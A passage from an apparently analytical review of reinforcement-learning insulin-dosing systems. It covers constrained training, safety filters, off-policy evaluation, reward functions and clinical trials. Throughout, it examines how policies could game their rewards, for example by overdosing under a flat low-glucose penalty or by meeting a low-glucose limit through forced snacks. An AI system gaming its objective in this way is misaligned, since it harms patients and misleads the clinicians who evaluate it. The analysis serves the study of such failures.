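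A run ends when glucose goes below 10 or above 600 mg/dL, and the policy loses 2 points for every step that remains. This deduction is meant to stop a policy from gaining by ending a run early. In a one-day run, a glucose crash after an hour loses 552 points. The penalty for ignoring high glucose reaches 2 points per step only at 580 mg/dL, so a policy almost never gains by letting glucose rise to the upper limit. But the deduction shrinks as the day goes on, and a fatal crash with one hour left loses only 24 points.

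Kwon and colleagues set the limit on total cost at 100 for all eight algorithms they tested. If the limit applies to the undiscounted total for a one-day training run, a policy could keep a patient at 50 mg/dL for nearly seven hours a day without exceeding it. In that case, much of the protection against low blood glucose must have come from the reward.

Kwon and colleagues trained each policy on a single virtual child, adolescent or adult, then tested it on the nine other patients in the same age group. For seven of the eight algorithms, time in range averaged 83% to 89% on the training patients and 74% to 78% on the new ones, while Kovatchev's risk index rose from 3.3–4.8 to 5.7–6.6. The eighth, PCPO, was badly trained and reached only 37% time in range even on its training patients.

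These algorithms enforce the limit on average for the patient they train on, so a person who is more sensitive to insulin can have many more lows under the same policy. Training on one patient is a harsh test, and training on many would probably make this difference smaller.

### Filtering doses at run time

A filter can check each action just before the patient receives it, and the policy does not need to be retrained. Kwon and colleagues tested two filters, one of which was rule-based. It blocks insulin and gives 15 grams of carbohydrate when glucose is below 70 mg/dL. It also blocks boluses when glucose is below 100 mg/dL and falling, and forces a bolus when glucose is above 250 mg/dL and little insulin from earlier doses is still active.

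The predictive filter uses a neural network to forecast glucose over the next two hours for each of the policy's most likely actions. If a forecast drops below 80 mg/dL or goes too high, the filter makes that action much less likely. When glucose is already below 60 mg/dL, the filter blocks insulin and gives carbohydrate.

The table shows results for new patients with type 1 diabetes. PPO-Lag adjusts λ as described earlier, and CPO enforces the limit at each training update. The last two columns give the frequency of low and high events. These frequencies and time in range do not add up to 100%, so the frequencies can't be compared directly with the 4% rule.

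| Algorithm | Filter | Time in range | Risk index | Low events | High events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | None | 81.7% | 4.8 | 12.4% | 0.3% |
| CPO | Rule-based | 82.7% | 6.0 | 1.8% | 7.1% |
| CPO | Predictive | 86.9% | 3.2 | 5.5% | 0.2% |
| PPO-Lag | None | 78.7% | 5.5 | 13.3% | 2.0% |
| PPO-Lag | Rule-based | 73.2% | 9.4 | 3.5% | 14.2% |
| PPO-Lag | Predictive | 85.8% | 3.9 | 4.0% | 2.4% |

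The rule-based filter prevented the most lows but worsened Kovatchev's risk index. Kwon and colleagues attribute the worse index to a cycle in which a forced bolus lowers glucose too far and the rescue carbohydrate sends it up again. Clinicians would choose the rule-based filter if they cared only about lows and the predictive filter if they trusted the index.

In type 2 diabetes with a pump, the predictive filter raised CPO's time in range from 82% to 95%. It could not make up for PCPO's poor policy, because it can only choose among actions that are already likely under the policy. It also intervened in more than a quarter of CPO's and PPO-Lag's decisions, so it did a large share of the dosing rather than acting only in emergencies. When simulated patients followed only half of the recommendations, PPO-Lag with the filter still kept them in range 81% of the time across all three conditions,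 compared with 84% when they followed all of them.

Kwon and colleagues prove that if the forecast is unlikely to be more than 10 mg/dL too high, an action that passes this filter's 80 mg/dL check is equally unlikely to take glucose below 70 within the forecast period. They justify the 10 mg/dL margin by citing a typical forecast error of about 4 mg/dL. But in a separate test on new patients with type 1 diabetes, the average error was 13 mg/dL for adults and 30 for children, so the margin would often be too small. They also switch off the forecasts between 60 and 80 mg/dL, because small errors there led to repeated, unnecessary snacks.

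*Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (Liu, Zhang and Zhou, 2025) describes a filter that checks proposed doses one at a time against a 30-minute glucose forecast. If a dose fails, the filter searches for the largest smaller dose that passes, or gives none. Even with this filter, virtual adults spent 8.8% of the time below 70 mg/dL, more than twice the 4% limit, and 83.8% in range. Most of a dose's effect comes after the 30 minutes covered by the forecast, and the filter skips the forecast check when glucose is high and rising.

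### Is a limit easier to write than a reward?

Laidlaw and colleagues object that constrained reinforcement learning only shifts the difficulty from specifying a reward to specifying constraints and their weights. The testbed's cost function supports their objection. It has six weights, which make a glucose reading of 50 mg/dL about as bad as one of 280 mg/dL, and the cost limit of 100 has no obvious clinical meaning.

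Even the low-glucose measure in the bolus experiment contains a trade-off. It penalises every reading below 108 mg/dL, and an hour at 54 counts the same as about nine hours at 90. A new range that removed ten hours at 90 and added one at 54 would therefore count as an improvement.

The best argument for limits is that clinicians can often state them more reliably than they can weigh one harm against another. Thomas and colleagues point out that users only have to recognise a bad outcome, not know which policies cause it. The American Diabetes Association committee agreed on a limit of 4% of time below 70 mg/dL for most adults, but the panels behind GRADE and the GRI disagreed even about whether a reading of 65 is worse than one of 200. Anyone with a CGM record can also check whether the limit was met, whereas there is no such direct test for a penalty weight.

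The reply seems to me only partly right about the 4% rule, because a limit also sets a trade-off between low readings and other benefits. Up to 4%, an extra low reading carries no penalty, and above 4%, no benefit can justify another low reading. Few clinicians would consider 1% and 3.9% equally good, or 3.9% and 4.1% very different. The reward therefore still has to penalise low readings within the limit, and someone still has to choose that penalty.

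### Obeying the 4% rule and treating badly

The 4% limit allows about 58 minutes a day. In the breakfast example, the oversized bolus left glucose at 45 mg/dL for 45 minutes, or 3.1% of the day, which is within the limit. If the reward counted only time in range, a constrained policy would still select that dose. A second limit, such as 1% of the day below 54 mg/dL, would exclude it.

Giving too little insulin also satisfies the rule. Liu, Zhang and Zhou compared their controller with a fixed dosing scheme that never let glucose fall below 70 mg/dL. Patients on the fixed scheme averaged 212 mg/dL and were in range only 15% of the time. A designer could add a minimum time in range, but for some patients there may be no available policy that meets both limits. An algorithm like the one for the bolus calculator would then return no solution, and the patient would stay on the existing treatment.

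Averaging can hide dangerous episodes. A 4% limit on low glucose readings allows more than 13 hours of lows over two weeks, which could all fall on two nights. Constrained training usually also averages over many simulated runs, so nine runs without lows and one with 36% of readings low would average 3.6% and pass. Applying the limit to each night or each run would prevent this, but checking that the limit is met would need more data.

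The choice of baseline matters too. The bolus experiment required only that lows not increase, so a patient who already spent 10% of the time below 70 mg/dL could stay at that level, while a patient at 0.5% with very high glucose could not move to 1%, although the 4% rule would allow it. Thomas and colleagues note that their algorithm can use a fixed threshold instead.

A policy that can recommend meals could also comply with the rule by giving too much insulin and then prescribing snacks to keep glucose above 70 mg/dL. The patient would gain weight and have to eat on the program's schedule, but the CGM readings would still meet the rule. A designer could limit the recommended carbohydrate, but only after thinking of the problem. Thomas and colleagues say their framework does not address undesirable behaviour that the user never considered.

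## Evidence from patient records and trials

None of the learned policies described so far has dosed a real person. Hospital records describe real patients, with illnesses and drug effects that the simulators leave out. But they show only what happened after the doses clinicians gave, not what a patient's glucose would have been after a different dose.

### Estimating the return of an untried policy

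*Off-policy evaluation* uses records made under one policy to estimate the return that another policy would earn. One method, importance sampling, weights each patient's record. For every decision, it divides the new policy's probability of choosing the recorded dose by the clinicians' probability of choosing it, then multiplies these ratios to get the record's weight. Because the ratios are multiplied, a handful of patients can determine the result. For example, a patient whose ratio was 1.6 at each of 24 hourly decisions would count almost 80,000 times as much as one whose ratios were all 1.

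Another method, fitted Q-evaluation, trains a network, Q(s, a), to predict the return from giving dose a in state s and following the new policy, π, afterwards. Training moves each prediction towards

r + γ·Q(s′, π(s′))

The records supply the reward, r, and the next state, s′, but the next dose, π(s′), comes from the new policy. If no clinician gave such a dose to a similar patient, the network has to extrapolate.

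Both methods estimate the return under whatever reward function the researcher supplies, usually the one used in training. They can therefore reveal a badly trained policy but not gaming. If a reward function scores 40 mg/dL the same as 230, and a policy replaces hours at 230 with hours at 40, even a perfect estimate will show no loss. A researcher could check for this by repeating the calculation with a different reward, such as −1 for every hour below 54 mg/dL and 0 for every other hour. This takes little extra work, but the estimate would be uncertain if the records contained few lows.

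### GLUCOSE and its reward

Desman, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*, introduced GLUCOSE, a policy that recommends an insulin dose every hour during a patient's first day in intensive care. The stress of heart surgery often raises glucose even in people without diabetes, and only about 15% of the patients in the development data had a diabetes diagnosis. With x as glucose in mg/dL, the reward for each hour is:

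- below 70: −1
- from 70 to 140: 3x/175 − 2.2
- from 140 to 180: 0.2
- from 180 to 220: 5.6 − 0.03x
- 220 or above: −1

The reward then loses 0.001 times the square of the dose in units. A dose of 10 units, the largest allowed, costs 0.1 points.

The highest-scoring range, 140–180 mg/dL, is a recommended target for critically ill patients and is higher than the usual goals for people at home. A reading of 100 scores 3 × 100/175 − 2.2, or −0.49, about the same as a reading of 203. Holding a patient at 195 all day scores −0.25 an hour, slightly better than the −0.31 for holding them at 110. Yet the Society of Thoracic Surgeons recommends staying below 180, and Desman and colleagues themselves define appropriate control as 70 to 180.

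The reward is flat below a glucose reading of 70, so the policy receives no further penalty if low glucose keeps falling. A reading of 40 is penalized no more than one of 69 or 230. The glucose target came from guidelines, but Desman and colleagues explain the size of the scores mainly by the need for stable training, not by a clinical comparison of low and high glucose.

The discount factor of 0.67 makes the flat floor more dangerous because a reward three hours later gets only 30% of the weight of an immediate one. In this invented example, a patient's glucose starts at 250 mg/dL, and the patient receives either a careful dose or an overdose.

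| Dose | After 1 hour | 2 hours | 3 hours | 4 hours and later | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 units | 230 | 220 | 200 | 170 | −1.68 |
| 10 units | 190 | 150 | 90 | 40 | −1.27 |

The overdose scores better, even though it leaves the patient at 40 mg/dL indefinitely, because it avoids two early hours at −1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the careful dose would score −0.78 and the overdose −7.84. Desman and colleagues chose the lower factor because glucose changes quickly and they wanted the policy to respond to immediate danger. A dose that brought glucose down just as fast and then held it at 150 would score higher than both. The reward therefore favours an overdose only when a fast correction is likely to overshoot.

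### What might keep the policy off the floor

Several other parts of the method make such overdoses less likely. The reward starts to fall when glucose drops below 140 mg/dL, which gives the policy an incentive to stop lowering it well before 70. The cap of 10 units an hour rules out the largest doses. The penalty on the dose probably matters less, since lowering one hour's reading from 220 to 170 gains 1.2 points, twelve times the penalty for the maximum dose.

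The strongest protection against gaming is probably the training algorithm, conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated return of doses that are rare in the records for similar patients. Clinicians seldom give large doses to someone whose glucose is already near normal, so the policy would recommend one only if the evidence for it were strong. The algorithm therefore tends to keep the policy close to a reference policy, in this case the practice of the hospital's own clinicians.

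GLUCOSE also learns the full distribution of possible returns instead of only the average, which Desman and colleagues expect to help with rare events such as hypoglycaemia. But those returns are calculated from the same rewards, so the distribution cannot distinguish a patient whose glucose might fall to 65 from one whose glucose might fall to 35. The researchers did not test these protections separately.

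### Better than clinicians, by its own reward

Desman and colleagues trained GLUCOSE on 5,228 patients from one hospital and tested it on 920 others from the same hospital and 649 from a database covering many hospitals. Fitted Q-evaluation gave these average returns:

| Patients | GLUCOSE | Treating clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Same hospital | 0.00 | −1.29 |
| Other hospitals | −0.63 | −1.02 |

At the discount factor used in training, a patient whose glucose stayed between 140 and 180 mg/dL without insulin would score about 0.61, the highest possible return. Desman and colleagues trained 200 models and kept the one that did best on the 920 test patients. Part of its lead on those patients may therefore be luck, which makes the result from other hospitals more trustworthy.

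The comparison also scores clinicians against a target they may not have been aiming for. A clinician who tried to keep glucose below 180 mg/dL and brought it to 110 lost points every hour. Doses differed most at around 140 mg/dL, where clinicians at the first hospital gave an average of 5.9 units and GLUCOSE recommended 1.8. The lower dose may well be safer, but some of the estimated improvement could come from letting glucose settle at a higher level, which the reward favours by design.

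Patients whose clinicians happened to give doses close to GLUCOSE's recommendations spent the most time in range. This is weak evidence for the policy, because stable patients need little insulin and almost any sensible method would recommend similar doses for them.

### Clinicians check the doses

A review by clinicians is a better test for gaming because the clinicians did not use the reward. Two endocrinologists chose hourly doses for 20 patients, ten from each set of records. They could see the whole day, including later hours, whereas GLUCOSE received only the information available at each hour. The table shows the average difference from the endocrinologists' doses, in units.

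| Who chose the doses | Same hospital | Other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Treating clinicians | 1.97 | 2.24 |
| GLUCOSE | 0.90 | 1.90 |
| Senior intensive-care doctors, with hindsight | 0.82 | 1.58 |
| Junior intensive-care doctors, with hindsight | 1.15 | 2.15 |
| Nurse practitioners, with hindsight | 1.23 | 2.28 |

GLUCOSE was significantly closer to the endocrinologists than the treating clinicians had been, but its differences from the other three groups could be due to chance. Two more senior doctors then rated all the dosing plans for safety, effectiveness and acceptability without knowing who or what had produced them. They rated GLUCOSE's plans at least as highly as the human plans.

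This review would probably have caught a policy that had learned to give massive overdoses, but it could have missed a subtler fault. Every hour, GLUCOSE received the glucose level that resulted from the treating clinicians' doses, not from its own earlier recommendations, so small errors could not build up over a day as they did in Laidlaw and colleagues' simulations. Hypoglycaemia also affected only about 7% of patients in each database, so a sample of 20 would include one or two.

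### Estimates that change with the method

In the doctoral thesis *Dynamic Treatment Regime for Electronic Health Record*, Luo (2025) used records from intensive-care patients treated with insulin to test importance sampling on policies that should perform badly. Importance sampling requires the clinicians' probability of choosing each dose, which Luo estimated with four models. All four predicted the clinicians' doses very well, but a policy of never giving insulin scored 37 with two of them, 59 with the third and 75 with the fourth.

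Luo then averaged over the four models and capped the importance weights at 1. By that measure, clinicians scored 95.7, and the best of six learned policies, which also used conservative Q-learning, scored 90.4. Four of the others scored between 26 and 28 and gave three to seven times as much insulin as the clinicians. Luo argues that an algorithm which easily beats trained clinicians on old records usually owes its success to optimism or a flawed evaluation.

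This does not refute the GLUCOSE result, because the patients, reward and evaluation method were all different. Luo's method is also biased, since it scored a policy of constant maximum doses at −26 when the lowest possible return was 0. Luo attributes this to the cap and accepts it as an error on the side of caution. But a method that lowers a policy's score for departing from clinicians' decisions could also miss a real improvement.

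### Records averaged over time

Most learning algorithms expect decisions at regular intervals, so researchers often average hospital records into time blocks, a practice called temporal resampling. GLUCOSE uses one-hour blocks. Longer blocks led to poor policies in the simulated experiments described earlier. *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) explains how this happens.

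Averaging can put cause and effect in the wrong order. Suppose a patient eats at 12:30 and a nurse raises the insulin at 12:40. In two-hour blocks, the insulin belongs to the decision for 12:00 to 14:00, which the algorithm pairs with observations from 10:00 to 12:00. The meal first appears in the observations for the 14:00 decision, so a policy trained on this record could learn to raise insulin before there is any sign of food. Averaging the observations over the same block as the dose would create a different error, because the observations would then include effects of the dose the policy is trying to choose.

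Splitting records into shorter steps also misleads the policy about how often it can act. If a clinician leaves an infusion unchanged for an hour, dividing that hour into six ten-minute decisions teaches the policy that it can correct itself every ten minutes, when in use the next chance may come two hours later. Policies trained on records split this way still did better than those trained on two-hour blocks, which did better than those trained on four-hour blocks. The best policies were trained on the original records, with later rewards discounted according to the actual time between decisions.

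Fitted Q-evaluation was reasonably accurate on the original and split records. The inflated estimates mentioned earlier occurred only on averaged records, where the evaluation relied on the same distorted sequence of events as the training. Inflated estimates could hide reward hacking by making a harmful policy look good, though they are not reward hacking themselves. Frost and colleagues did not test one-hour blocks, which would probably distort the records less.

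### A glucose of 80 reported as success

*Personalized Type 1 Diabetes Management* (Taku, Gupta and Singhal, 2026) used the records of 12 people with type 1 diabetes to set up a simulation and trained a policy in it for ten runs. The reward function gives a bonus for glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL and penalties outside that range. According to the abstract, the policy achieved a mean glucose of 80.06 mg/dL and a reward of 10, the maximum.

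The paper reports an average glucose of 80.06 mg/dL, which would be alarming, and 64.06% of time in range. If both figures describe the same readings, and no reading was below 40 mg/dL, then at least 21% of the readings were below 70, far above the usual 4% limit. The in-range readings alone would contribute at least 44.8 to the average, which leaves too little for many of the others to be above 180.

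In the body of the paper, however, 80.06 is the glucose level in one simulated state, at noon, an hour after a meal and an hour after the last insulin dose. That is less alarming but hardly a success, because the level is only 10 mg/dL above the hypoglycaemia threshold of 70 mg/dL, and Taku and colleagues put the peak effect of rapid-acting insulin at 90 to 120 minutes. If one unit lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL, about a quarter of a unit still to act would take this person below 70, unless glucose still being absorbed from the meal made up for it. The reward of 10 reflects only that the current reading is in range.

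The other results do not show whether the policy doses safely. Taku and colleagues report an average error of 9.85 mg/dL for the policy, but this is the difference between predicted and recorded glucose, so it measures forecasting. They also report 62.10% of time in range for a second model that only forecasts. Because that model gives no insulin, the percentage must describe its predictions, which largely reflect how the 12 people had treated themselves. If the policy's 64.06% was calculated the same way, a policy with dangerous doses could have scored just as well.

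They give no figure for time below range, so a reader cannot tell how much of the remaining 36% was low. Such a figure would be hard to interpret anyway, because many of the glucose entries are close to zero, which no patient would survive. Twelve people wearing sensors for eight weeks would produce about 194,000 five-minute readings, but the extracted data has 1.19 million rows. Many of the near-zero entries may therefore be rows for other events, such as exercise, with no glucose value.

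Taku and colleagues also cite the reading of 80.06 and its full reward as signs that their changes made the simulation more realistic. They therefore used the reward as evidence for both the policy and the simulator in which the policy earned it. Nothing in the paper shows that the policy gamed its reward, but this evaluation would have looked much the same if it had.

### RL-DITR: staying close to physicians' doses

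Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, used a learned policy to treat patients. Their system, RL-DITR, recommends insulin injections for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. They developed it from the records of 12,981 patients in Shanghai, dividing each day into seven periods around meals and bedtime.

The reward is −1 below 70 mg/dL. For other readings it is

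1 − min(K(g), 15.5) / 7.75

where K is Kovatchev's risk function, which the paper attributes to Magni. (The paper also leaves out a bracket, as Fox and colleagues did. Taken literally, its version gives −1 for every reading.) With the bracket restored, the reward can be compared with GLUCOSE's:

| Glucose (mg/dL) | GLUCOSE | RL-DITR |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | −1 | −1 |
| 70 | −1 | 0.00 |
| 100 | −0.49 | 0.94 |
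| 160 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| 180 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 200 | −0.40 | −0.50 |
| 230 | −1 | −1 |

The two rewards score a glucose level of 100 mg/dL very differently, partly because one is for intensive care and the other for an ordinary ward. Both have the same weakness at the extremes. Kovatchev's original function would have penalised 40 mg/dL far more than 69, but RL-DITR replaces that part of the curve with a flat line, so both levels receive the same penalty.

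Wang and colleagues first trained a patient model to predict how glucose would respond to insulin. Its average error was about 38 mg/dL, so a policy that only maximised its score in this model might have learned to exploit the model's mistakes. They therefore trained the policy on a loss with three parts:

L = L₁ + ε₁·L₂ + ε₂·L₃

L₁ favours recorded doses that led to high rewards, and L₂ does the same for doses the policy tried on the patient model. L₃ grows with the difference between the policy's dose and the physician's. Unlike inverse reinforcement learning, this method keeps the hand-written reward and uses the prescriptions to hold the policy near normal practice. L₃ compares doses one state at a time, so in principle small differences could still accumulate.

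In a test on 40 patients, RL-DITR and 15 physicians each recommended doses, and three specialists set the reference doses. RL-DITR's doses differed from the reference by an average of 1.18 units, compared with 1.46 for junior physicians, 1.27 for those with four to seven years' experience and 0.95 for senior physicians. In a separate blinded comparison at another hospital, specialists preferred RL-DITR's plan to the treating physician's in 64% of cases, and in 66% when they repeated the review at least two weeks later.

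### Trials in patients

Wang and colleagues then treated 16 patients for up to five days. Physicians checked the recommendations twice a day and accepted 90.2% of them. Between the first and last 24 hours, average finger-prick glucose fell from 200 to 155 mg/dL and time in range rose from 61.4% to 85.5%. Time below 70 mg/dL barely changed, from 1.2% to 1.3%. No patient had severe hypoglycaemia.

The trial had no control group, and its patients would probably have improved under ordinary care too, because they were admitted to improve their glucose and received standard meals and daily attention. The absence of severe episodes among 16 patients does not establish that such episodes are rare, since it is compatible with a true risk of up to about 17% per patient. The physicians' veto also limits the evidence the trial provides about gaming, because the strangest recommendations were most likely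 to be among the 10% that patients never received.

The same group ran a larger trial, reported in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025). It randomly assigned 149 patients at three Chinese hospitals to doses recommended by a system called iNCDSS or chosen by senior specialists. iNCDSS appears to be RL-DITR or a closely related system, since the paper describes the same kind of development and a proof-of-concept trial. The larger trial began recruiting in October 2021, eight months before the 16-patient study, so it was not a later stage of testing.

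| Over five days | iNCDSS | Senior physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Time in range | 76.4% | 73.6% |
| Time at 54–70 mg/dL | 3.3% | 3.1% |
| Time at 181–250 mg/dL | 15.7% | 18.2% |
| Time above 250 mg/dL | 4.0% | 4.2% |

Time in range was 2.7 percentage points higher with the system than with the physicians (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 8.0). Ying and colleagues had decided beforehand that the system would count as no worse than the physicians if the interval stayed above −6, and it did. The result does not show that the system was better, because the interval includes zero.

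This is the best evidence so far that a learned dosing system of this kind can treat patients without obvious gaming. Physicians accepted 752 of 760 recommendations, so they filtered out very little. Continuous glucose monitors measured the outcome, and neither the physicians nor the system used the monitors' readings. If the system had kept finger-prick readings in range by causing lows at night or between tests, the monitors should have recorded those lows.

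The trial still tested the reward together with other safeguards. If the system was RL-DITR, its training had kept its doses close to those physicians chose, and a physician reviewed its recommendations every morning. The patients were in hospital for only five days, which left little time for rare failures to appear. None of the 75 patients had severe hypoglycaemia, but this is compatible with a true risk of up to about 4% per patient over five days.

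Few other trials exist. In *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026) searched for randomised trials of any AI-assisted insulin dosing up to July 2026 and found seven, including Ying and colleagues' study. Five involved adults with type 1 diabetes. The review groups the systems into decision support, adaptive bolus calculators, conversational assistants and several kinds of automated pump, but does not list reinforcement learning as a category. In one of the pump trials, six adults spent a week on a neural network that closely reproduced the doses of an existing controller. Because the network was built to copy that controller, it had no glucose reward to game, so its good results are not evidence about reward design.
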